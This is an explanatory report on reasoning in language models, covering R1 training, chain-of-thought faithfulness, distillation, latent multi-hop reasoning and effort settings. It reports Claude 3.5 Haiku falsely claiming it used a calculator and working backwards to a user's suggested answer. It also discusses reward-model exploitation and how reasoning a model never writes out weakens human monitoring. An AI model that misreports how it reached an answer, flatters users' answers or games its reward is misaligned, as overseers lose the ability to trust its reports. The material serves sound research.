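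The responses also grew longer, often to thousands of tokens, although the program did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Longer reasoning apparently became more common because it produced more correct answers.

The model may not have invented these habits, though Guo and colleagues describe them as emerging naturally. Its original training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model had already seen a good deal of written reasoning and could produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the solutions that worked.

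R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek produced the final model, R1, by training on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and then training further on reasoning and general tasks. The table includes an intermediate version, Dev1, which was trained on the new examples but had only part of the later training.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 | R1 |
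|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.9% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1444 rating | 1534 rating | 2029 rating |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3% | 17.8% | 30.1% |

The more readable examples at first made the model much worse at AIME problems, and it needed further training to recover. The final model was no better than R1-Zero at short factual questions. More reasoning can help a model use what it knows, but can't easily supply a fact the model never learned.

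As in board games, the method depends on a reliable way to judge the result. No simple rule can score an essay, so DeepSeek used other neural networks to score general responses. It limited this part of the training to 400 steps because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit those networks' mistakes.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model could compute an answer immediately and then write a plausible justification for it. To test whether models do this, He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, replaced the chains with meaningless filler, and made the models answer at once. If the models had computed their answers before writing the chains, they should still have got most of them right.

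On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. On the 2024 AIME, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points. Most of the correct answers therefore depended on what the models had written.

He and colleagues also cut the chains short. Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the AIME problems with the first quarter of its reasoning, 33% with the first half and 60% with the first three-quarters. These figures closely follow how often the retained text already contained the correct answer (16%, 38% and 68%). The model evidently kept finding answers as it wrote.

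Rearranging the sentences in the chain hardly affected accuracy, while rearranging the individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain. The order of the steps matters while the model is working out the answer, but much less once the answer is written down, because the model then mainly has to find the sentence that states it.

These results don't prove that the problems were too long for a single pass. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the 60-state problem in ordinary language. Without a chain, the models scored at most 3%. They did equally badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, which a single pass can do in principle. Models that have learned to reason in writing may do worse than a single pass allows when they have to answer immediately. Writing out the steps doesn't make them reliable either. Even with its full chain, Qwen3-32B solved only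 62% of the four-step problems and 29% of the eight-step ones.

Written reasoning can also affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity matched the calculation it wrote down. For the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think it probably guessed.

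In the third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5, wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning reached the user's new answer. The written steps led to the answer, but the model had produced them by working backwards from it. The same model also misdescribed its simple addition when asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones and carried the 1, but its internal activity showed the two parallel routes.

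These are a few artificial examples from a model without the long reasoning training that R1 received. He and colleagues cite other studies showing that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer. Their theorems require a chain to contain useful intermediate results when a problem has too many dependent steps for one pass, but they don't require the chain to be understandable to people.

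DeepSeek's training shows why a model's written reasoning can be misleading even when its answer is right. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, so a misleading explanation did not lower it. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made it easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

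## Training models to answer without written reasoning

A reasoning model may run thousands of forward passes to answer one question, and it repeats the work whenever someone asks something similar. A developer can instead train the model to give the answer without written reasoning. The training takes a lot of computation, but only once, and each later answer takes less. Computer scientists call this *amortization*, after the financial term for spreading a cost over time.

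### Paying once and reusing the result

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described amortized inference as doing computation in advance so that a program can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argued that people do something similar. Most inference programs are memoryless, so repeating a question takes them as much work as the first time. People, by contrast, may struggle at first to see a Dalmatian in a picture of black and white blotches, but they recognise it immediately when they see the picture again.

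Exact repeats of a question are rare, so Gershman and Goodman tested whether people reuse one answer as part of another. Participants imagined an enemy trying to bribe an army's officers. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal.

If both of a captain's subordinates have defected, the chance that the captain has defected is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84. Suppose a second captain is known to have defected. Someone who remembers 0.84 can work out the chance that the general has defected without going back to the subordinates. Based on the first captain alone, that chance is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.64, and the second captain's defection raises it to 0.80.

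In the first experiment, with 146 people, answers to the two questions were correlated (0.28) when the simpler question came first, but not when it came later. In a second experiment, people also sped up more on the harder question when they had already answered the simpler one. The differences between the groups were barely statistically significant, so this evidence of reuse is suggestive.

A system that answers from past computation also depends on which questions it has practised. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) proposed that people learn to make inferences that suit the questions they usually face. On this theory, people sometimes underweight new evidence and sometimes underweight base rates. The researchers could produce either error by changing the mix of questions.

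As with PRODIGY's learned rules, training pays for itself only if the questions come up often enough:

break-even number of questions = training cost / (cost of a slow answer − cost of a fast answer)

Suppose training takes as much computation as writing 100 million tokens, a slow answer takes 1,020 tokens and a fast one takes 20. Each fast answer saves 1,000 tokens, so the savings equal the computation used in training after 100,000 questions. This calculation assumes that the fast answers are as good as the slow ones.

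### Training on the answers alone

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the most direct method. They use "System 1" for a language model that answers immediately and "System 2" for any procedure in which the model writes something else first. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect questions. Nobody has to supply the correct answers.
2. Have the model answer each question several times by a slow method.
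3. Keep an answer only if the attempts agree well enough, and throw away the intermediate text.
4. Train the same model to give the remaining answers directly.

Developers more often use distillation to train a small model on text from a large one. If the small model learns to copy the large model's written reasoning, it can still be slow to answer because it has to write that reasoning first. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs roughly a tenth of the computation for each token, but it still needs 1,000 sequential passes to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Yu and colleagues instead kept the model the same size and trained it to answer without writing out its reasoning.

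"Distilling System 2 into System 1" tested four slow methods with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. In Rephrase and Respond, the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers it. In System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the prompt to leave out irrelevant or biased material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, used here to judge which of two replies is better, the model lists several criteria, scores the replies on each and combines the scores. The fourth method was ordinary chain of thought.

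| Task | Slow method | Immediate answer | Slow answer | After distillation | Tokens, slow → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of words | Rephrase and Respond | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | Rephrase and Respond | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | System 2 Attention | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
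| Judge replies (agreement with people) | Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Grade-school maths problems | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

In three of the first four tasks, the distilled model did better than the slow method it had learned from. Filtering the training data helps explain this. When judging replies, for example, the slow method sometimes changed its verdict if the two replies swapped places. Yu and colleagues kept only pairs where it chose the same winner in both orders. The share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 30.4% with the slow method to 12.2% after distillation.

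On the last-letter task, more than half of the improvement did not require the slow method. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own immediate answers, after the same kind of majority vote, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. The same control produced no gain on the coin problems, where rephrasing the question evidently mattered.

The judging task saves the most computation. Yu and colleagues had 19,672 pairs of replies, and judging each pair twice, at about 2,118 tokens per judgment, takes some 83 million tokens. Training then ran for 600 steps of about 131,000 tokens each, or 79 million in total. If training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one, the whole process takes as much as writing about 319 million tokens. Each later judgment saves about 2,114 tokens, so the savings exceed the computation used after roughly 150,000 judgments.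 A company that uses a model to grade millions of replies would easily reach that number.

Chain of thought solved more than half of the maths problems, but training the model on the resulting answers did not improve it. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems need a different kind of reasoning, but do not identify a cause. The training data had obvious weaknesses, with only 7,461 examples and 43% of the answers wrong even after a majority vote among ten attempts. A bare number also gives the model little information about how to solve other problems.

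### Removing the steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started training with the intermediate steps written out, then removed them a few at a time. In their example, 12 × 34, the intermediate steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes every number with its digits reversed because that makes the problem easier to learn.

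| Stage | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model has to produce the rest of the text without the missing tokens, so it learns to do the reasoning in those tokens internally. Deng and colleagues call this *stepwise internalization*. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, using 808,000 training problems for each size of multiplication.

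| Digits in each number | Writes all the steps | Trained on answers alone | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the full written method takes 246 tokens of intermediate steps. The trained model skipped them all and answered 11 times as fast.

This is consistent with the theorems about the limits of a single pass, because long multiplication reduces to adding a list of numbers. The model also writes its answer one digit at a time, and each digit gives it another pass. Problems like the shuffled cups, in which each step depends on the one before, would be harder to learn to solve without written reasoning.

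Training was fragile. The model often lost accuracy when Deng and colleagues removed more reasoning tokens, and it didn't always recover. Training on seven-digit numbers failed when they removed 16 tokens per pass through the training data instead of 8. In two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random starting conditions, only one model learned the task. With 11-digit numbers, the model couldn't learn to do every step without writing it out. A version that still wrote some of the steps was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

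The method also made some progress on the maths problems where Yu and colleagues had failed. Mistral 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters as their model, solved 51% without written steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, a smaller model, gained much less, solving 31%, compared with 28% after training on answers alone and 74% with written steps.

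Deng and colleagues had about 378,000 training problems, some 50 times as many as Yu and colleagues. Since even training on answers alone worked fairly well with this much data, the earlier failure probably had more to do with the training examples than with any limit on what a model can answer immediately. The base models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

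Other methods try to preserve the steps in some internal form. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a separate network learns to predict the internal states of a teacher model that writes out its steps. Deng and colleagues report that this reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication. Later methods give the model extra steps before its answer, but the model carries the results forward as internal numbers instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains each of these steps separately, whereas an earlier method, Coconut, gave feedback only on the final answer. These models save time by taking fewer steps, but they don't answer immediately.

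### Mixing complete and partial reasoning

Stepwise internalization produces a model that no longer writes its steps. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained one network to answer with or without them. The training examples came from running A*, a standard program for finding shortest routes, on mazes. A record of its search lists each square it adds to consider, each square it finishes with, and the estimated length of the route to each.

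Each time a maze came up in training, the program chose at random how much of this record to show:

| What the program removed | Share of training examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| The entries for finished squares | 16.7% |
| Those entries and all the cost estimates | 16.7% |
| All of the above and 30% of the remaining entries | 16.7% |
| The whole record, leaving only the route | 5% |

After training, a control token determines whether Dualformer writes out a search or gives the route immediately. On unseen 30-by-30 mazes, its immediate answers included a shortest route for 80% of mazes, compared with about 30% for a network trained only on routes. Only one in 20 of Dualformer's training examples required an immediate answer, so training on searches must have improved its immediate answers too.

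The 80% figure counts a maze as solved if any of 64 attempts finds a shortest route, so it overstates how often a single attempt does. Dualformer's attempts still averaged above 0.9 on a score that combines success with shortness of route, where 1 is perfect.

Training on partial records also improved Dualformer's slow answers. When it wrote out a search, it found a shortest route for 97.6% of mazes, compared with 93.3% for a network trained on complete records, and it wrote 45.5% fewer steps. However, Su and colleagues chose what to omit based on the structure of one search program, and it is less obvious which parts of an ordinary argument a trainer can safely leave out.

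### Repeating the process

If a model can absorb the results of slow reasoning, the improved model can serve as the starting point for more slow reasoning. AlphaZero learned board games in this way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version for tasks that have no rules for scoring the result, called *iterated distillation and amplification*:

1. Start with a fast model that gives helpful answers to simple questions.
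2. Amplify it. A person takes a harder question, splits it into parts, puts the parts to many copies of the model and combines their answers.
3. Distil the result. Train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
4. Repeat with the new model in place of the old one.

If each round combines ten calls to the model, then after three rounds of perfect distillation, one direct answer would replace 10³ = 1,000 calls to the original model. Without distillation, the person would have to organise all 1,000 calls.

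Christiano wanted to make models more capable while keeping them aligned with what people want. A person can't reliably judge an answer that took a thousand steps to work out, but may be able to judge how to split a question and whether ten sub-answers fit together. He hoped that if the first model tries to help and the person directs the work, the team will also try to help, and a model trained to imitate the team will do the same.

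The main worry is that distillation may fail, because training compares only the models' outputs. A new model could match the team on every training question by learning to give answers that the person finds convincing, even though the team was trying to give true ones. Their answers would differ only on other questions, and the next round would build on the changed model. If each round has a 2% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault after 20 rounds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

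Supporters can reply that amplification also gives the person a chance to catch errors, for instance by asking several copies of the model the same question. If three copies were each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote is useful for filtering out occasional errors but does little about those the model makes consistently. When Yu and colleagues took a majority vote among ten chains of thought, accuracy on the maths test rose only from 53% to 59%.

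An outside check works better where one exists. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) periodically retrains a fast network on the successful routes that a slow planner finds around obstacles for a simulated robot. A route counts as a success only if it reaches the goal without a collision, which a program can verify exactly. Christiano's proposal is meant for questions where nobody can run such a test.

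The reasoning across 1,000 calls may also contain far more steps that depend on earlier ones than a single pass can carry out. The distilled model could write out some of its reasoning, but it would then answer more slowly.

### What models can do without writing

When a model has learned to reason without writing out its steps, people cannot read them, so it is harder to notice a mistake or a bad intention. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much reasoning a model's design allows between readable points. Behavioural tests measure how much unwritten reasoning a model can actually do.

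In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested whether several models could answer multi-step questions immediately, without written reasoning. A two-hop question requires one fact to find another, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Greenblatt chose combinations that the models were unlikely to have memorised and could rarely guess.

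| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, though Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged reasoning by starting the model's reply for it and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some went undetected.

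Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored best when the prompt followed the question with meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The model processes the filler in parallel, which gives it more room for computation but no more layers. The gain might instead come from the filler acting as a cue that changes how the model approaches the question. In the models for which Greenblatt varied the amount of filler, accuracy rose smoothly with more of it, which fits the computation explanation better but doesn't rule out the cue.

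Models are much better at looking up several facts at once than at looking them up in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its score fell to 36%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 86% to 7%. The second task adds only one lookup, but the model can't begin it until it has the sum.

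The number of steps is only one obstacle. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables containing all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It apparently had enough layers for three lookups in a row, but had trouble using facts from its own memory in the right order.

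Whether a model can combine facts without written reasoning also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so they couldn't have seen the combinations before. Without writing anything down, the models could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned, but they failed to combine two invented facts.

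## Deciding when to think longer

A system that can either answer at once or reason step by step needs a *switch*, a mechanism that determines whether the system accepts the fast answer or keeps thinking. Theories in which people deliberate only when necessary require one. Developers of language models need one too, because written reasoning can make a response hundreds of times longer.

### The switch paradox

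If no answer comes to mind, a person has to deliberate, and if someone else points out a mistake, the person has a reason to think again. Deciding whether to think longer is hard when the person has a tempting answer and no outside help.

Suppose that only deliberation can reveal that the small tray of marbles offers better odds than the large one. To notice that "large tray" is wrong, a person would have to compare the proportions. But that comparison is the deliberation that the person hasn't yet decided to start. De Neys argues that every theory that reserves the better answer for slow thinking faces this paradox, and finds fault with the usual ways around it:

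- Slow thinking might watch for conflicts with intuition. To detect one, it would already need its own answer.
- A light form of deliberation might do the watching. If light deliberation can find the better answer, hard thinking is unnecessary. If it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuition.
- A separate third system might compare the fast and slow answers. It would still have to wait for the slow one.
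- Both kinds of thinking might always run together, as in Sloman's theory. This brings back the delay and wasted effort that Evans and Stanovich objected to.
- People might never start deliberating on their own when they have an intuitive answer. This is at least consistent, but it can't explain people who correct themselves without any prompt.

### Competing intuitions

De Neys's own solution is to drop exclusivity and let intuition supply both answers. Years of schoolwork with fractions may have made "small tray" an intuition too, though perhaps a weaker one than "large tray". The switch then only has to compare the strengths of the two intuitions, which takes no deliberation. De Neys suggests measuring uncertainty as

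U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold. It changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one intuition or finding an argument for the other, and it stops when U falls below the threshold again. With invented strengths and a threshold of 0.7, the marble problem might go like this:

| Person | "Large tray" | "Small tray" | U | Result |
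|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice with proportions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Picks the large tray at once |
| More practice | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Starts to deliberate |
| The same person, after comparing 1/10 with 9/100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Stops and picks the small tray |
| A great deal of practice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Picks the small tray at once |

The person in the first row has a little doubt, but not enough to start deliberating. This fits the finding that people who give the wrong answer are often less confident in it. Deliberation can also lead to the wrong answer. If the person in the second row spends the time looking for reasons to prefer the large tray, "small tray" may weaken to 0.5. U then falls to 0.6, and the person stops deliberating and chooses the large tray.

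The formula also covers cases where a person has only one intuition or none. With no intuition, U is 1 and deliberation starts. A single intuition of strength 0.8 gives a U of 0.2, so the person accepts it without deliberating. Under the model, then, someone with one strong but wrong intuition about a new kind of problem will never start to deliberate. De Neys accepts that the switch can miss cases like this, and claims only to explain how it can work at all.

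Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that psychologists already had a broader explanation of when people think longer. In the meta-reasoning framework that Thompson developed with Rakefet Ackerman, an intuitive answer comes with a *feeling of rightness*. People tend to accept the answer if the feeling is strong and to think further if it is weak. The feeling depends partly on whether other answers compete, as in De Neys's model, but also on how quickly and easily the answer came.

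They add that uncertainty can't explain why people sometimes feel certain that something is wrong. Many people who don't know the capital of Botswana are sure that it isn't Edinburgh. De Neys could treat "not Edinburgh" as a strong intuition. But someone can also be sure that their own answer is wrong and have no other answer. One intuition ("that's wrong") then dominates, so uncertainty (U) is low, even though the person clearly needs to keep thinking.

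De Neys replies that a weak feeling of rightness needs a cause. If nothing in fast thinking registers the better answer, "large tray" should feel as right as a correct answer would. This reply is somewhat persuasive for problems that look ordinary. But the warning can come from something other than the better answer. A person may have learned that short puzzles with obvious answers are often traps, and slow down without any idea of the right answer.

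### The value of thinking longer

De Neys's model has no term for the cost of deliberation, though he suggests adding one. Computer scientists started with the cost. In 1968 I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose its computations by how much they were likely to improve its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In simplified form, the *value of computation* is

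value = expected quality of the choice after thinking − expected quality of the best choice now − cost of thinking

The system keeps thinking while some computation has a positive value, and acts when none does. Yaxin Liu's summary of their work, *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), lists two kinds of computation that aren't worth doing: those that take more time than the improvement justifies and those that can't make a difference.

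Suppose a chess program estimates that move A gives it a 60% chance of winning and move B gives it 50%. A deeper search of B would revise B's figure to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. If the program moves now, it plays A and has a 60% chance of winning. If it searches first, half the time it finds that B is worth 80% and plays B, and otherwise it plays A. Its expected chance of winning is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, a gain of 10 points. But the search uses time it will need later in the game. If that lowers its chance of winning by 4 points, the net value of searching is 6 points.

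| Situation | Best chance now | Expected chance after search | Cost of time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B will turn out to be 80% or 20% | 60 | 70 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, but the program is short of time | 60 | 70 | 12 | −2 |
| B will turn out to be 55% or 45% | 60 | 60 | 4 | −4 |
| A and B both look like 60%; B will turn out to be 61% or 59% | 60 | 60.5 | 4 | −3.5 |

In the last row the two moves look equally good, so an uncertainty rule like De Neys's would start a search. But the value of computation is negative, because the program can gain almost nothing by finding out which move is better. De Neys gives the example of a man who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally and deliberates over which to have for dessert. His uncertainty is at its highest, but he has very little to lose by picking either one. When the stakes are high, a small doubt can justify a lot of checking, as with a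 doctor who is 95% sure of a dangerous prescription.

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, and doing it perfectly can be harder than solving the original problem. A common shortcut is to consider only one step of thinking at a time, but this can stop too soon. Suppose option A is at 60% and option B is at 50%, and two further searches are each equally likely to move B up or down by 8 points. One search can raise B only to 58%, which still leaves A ahead, so the shortcut gives each search no value. But there is a one-in-four chance that both searches raise B, taking it to 66%, 6 points above A, so the two searches together gain 1.5 points on average. If each search uses computation worth half a point, the program should start searching.

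A system can avoid most of this calculation by learning from experience which kinds of problem benefit from more thought. It then stores an estimate of the value of thinking, much as a model-free learner stores the value of an action. De Neys mentions this kind of learning as a way for fast thinking to reflect the effort that deliberation takes.

### Budgets, modes and routers

How long a language model thinks depends on a mixture of people's instructions and learned habits. The simplest method is to let the user choose. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models offered low, medium and high effort but no way to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in 2025, can work with or without a chain of thought. Users can also set a *budget*, a maximum number of reasoning tokens.

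Models do not follow a reasoning budget exactly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the length of the reasoning. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some models start reasoning even when the prompt tells them to go straight to the answer. A program can enforce a limit by cutting off the reasoning at the budget and inserting words that introduce a final answer.

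These settings leave the decision to someone who may not know how hard a question is. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a *router* to ChatGPT that sends each request either to a model that answers quickly or to one that reasons for longer. The router chooses based on signs such as how hard the request seems and whether the user asks for careful thought.

Other developers train a single model to make the choice. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason on hard problems and skip reasoning on simple ones. In *Thinker* (2025), a model gives a fast answer, checks it, and reasons at length only if it finds a mistake. It then summarises its slow reasoning. Training without the summary step reduced the accuracy of the model's fast answers from 26.8% to 24.8%. Checking can itself take a lot of computation, because the model often verified the same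 answer several times.

Routers avoid De Neys's paradox without producing two competing answers. A router can learn from past results which kinds of questions usually benefit from reasoning, so it doesn't need the answer to the current one. This approach can fail when a hard question looks easy. Checking the fast answer can catch some of these cases, and some systems use the model's confidence to decide whether to pass a question to a slower solver.

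### Effort settings in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 still have effort settings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do at these settings on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. A model's strict score is the chance that it answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

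| Model | Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Correct on one attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 14 | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| | Highest tested | 204 | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low | 29 | 90.9% | 63.1% |
| | Highest tested | 6,616 | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | 125 | 91.0% | 65.5% |
| | Highest tested | 2,951 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Low | 787 | 96.9% | 86.8% |
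| | Highest tested | 9,852 | 96.8% | 85.8% |

Companies count tokens differently, so the token figures are comparable only within a company. For the first three models, more effort mainly made correct answers more consistent. Even at low effort, these models solved some variant in every group at least once. Gemini 4 Neon used more than twelve times as many tokens at the higher setting but did no better.

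A little reasoning often gives most of the benefit. Without any reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a strict score of 8.0%. Low effort averaged 1,000 tokens and raised the score to 36.6%, while high effort averaged 3,473 and raised it to 44.7%. The first thousand tokens added 28.6 points, and the rest added about 3.3 points per thousand. Whether the extra reasoning is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, as the value of computation implies.

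OpenAI's newer models also seem better at keeping their reasoning short on easy questions. At the highest settings tested, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,653 tokens and had a strict score of 54.2%, while GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 274 tokens and scored 86.9%.

### Overthinking

Researchers call it *overthinking* when a model reasons for longer than is useful. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that wrote tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas in which reasoning brings little or no benefit. Most questions that gain little from reasoning ask for simple facts or general knowledge, whereas arithmetic, formal logic and strategic games usually benefit from longer thought.

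Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses an explanation from Wu and colleagues, in which every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a weak model can solve a problem in two large steps that are each 80% reliable, ten smaller steps that are each 98% reliable, or a hundred tiny steps that are each 99.5% reliable. Its overall accuracy would be 64%, 82% and 61% respectively, so ten steps would be best. A stronger model might be 97% reliable on each of the two large steps and 99% reliable on each of the ten smaller ones. Its overall accuracy would be 94% with two steps and 90% with ten, so two would be better. This would explain why Wu and colleagues found that the best length becomes shorter as models become more capable.

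A model may reason at length because it is stuck, so the length of a wrong response isn't always the cause of the error. *The Deterministic Horizon* also cites a study of *underthinking*, in which a model keeps abandoning unfinished lines of thought. Wrong responses in that study used 225% more tokens than correct ones and changed direction far more often. A strict length limit might cut off such a response sooner, but it wouldn't make the model finish a promising line of thought.

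The effect also depends on the kind of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer thinking helped models work out what a speaker really meant but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer to a question about physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer reasoning tends to accompany failure on questions about what other people believe. Models often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, trying to justify one of them. They did better when the researchers limited their reasoning or made them reach an answer before matching it to an option.

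### Tasks where deliberation also harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to predict where written reasoning would make language models perform worse. They tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words.

One task used an *artificial grammar*, a hidden set of rules for which letters can follow which. The model received 15 strings that obeyed the rules and had to judge whether a new string did too. Each invalid string differed from a valid one by a single letter. People can learn to tell such strings apart without being able to state the rules, and trying to state them can make their judgments worse. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Most of the other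 models also did worse with reasoning, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't.

The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of these problems, compared with 94.0% for immediate answers from GPT-4o. Reasoning may not account for the whole 36-point gap because these are different models, so the drop within GPT-4o is better evidence of reasoning's effect.

Reasoning also made all six models tested worse at picking out a face they had just seen. The faces all had the same hair, eye colour and other easily described features, so a verbal description was little use. In a third task, models learned labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. With reasoning, they needed up to 331% more passes through the examples to get every label right, apparently because they kept looking for a general rule.

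On the other three tasks, reasoning didn't consistently make models perform worse. Trying to explain how two statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing that the statements contradict each other, but most models improved, probably because they had learned formal logic. People also choose badly when they deliberate over too many features to remember, but a model has the full list in its prompt. In the last task, judging how far a glass can tilt before water spills, people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, while models did about equally well with or without reasoning.

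The comparison with people is therefore most useful where the difficulty comes from language itself, and less useful where people lack memory or training that a model has. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a case where weakening a learned association may be desirable. Tests of implicit bias may draw on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammar tasks, and reasoning reduced some of the models' biases.

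### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason longer. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When the distractions were code, it fell to about 80%.

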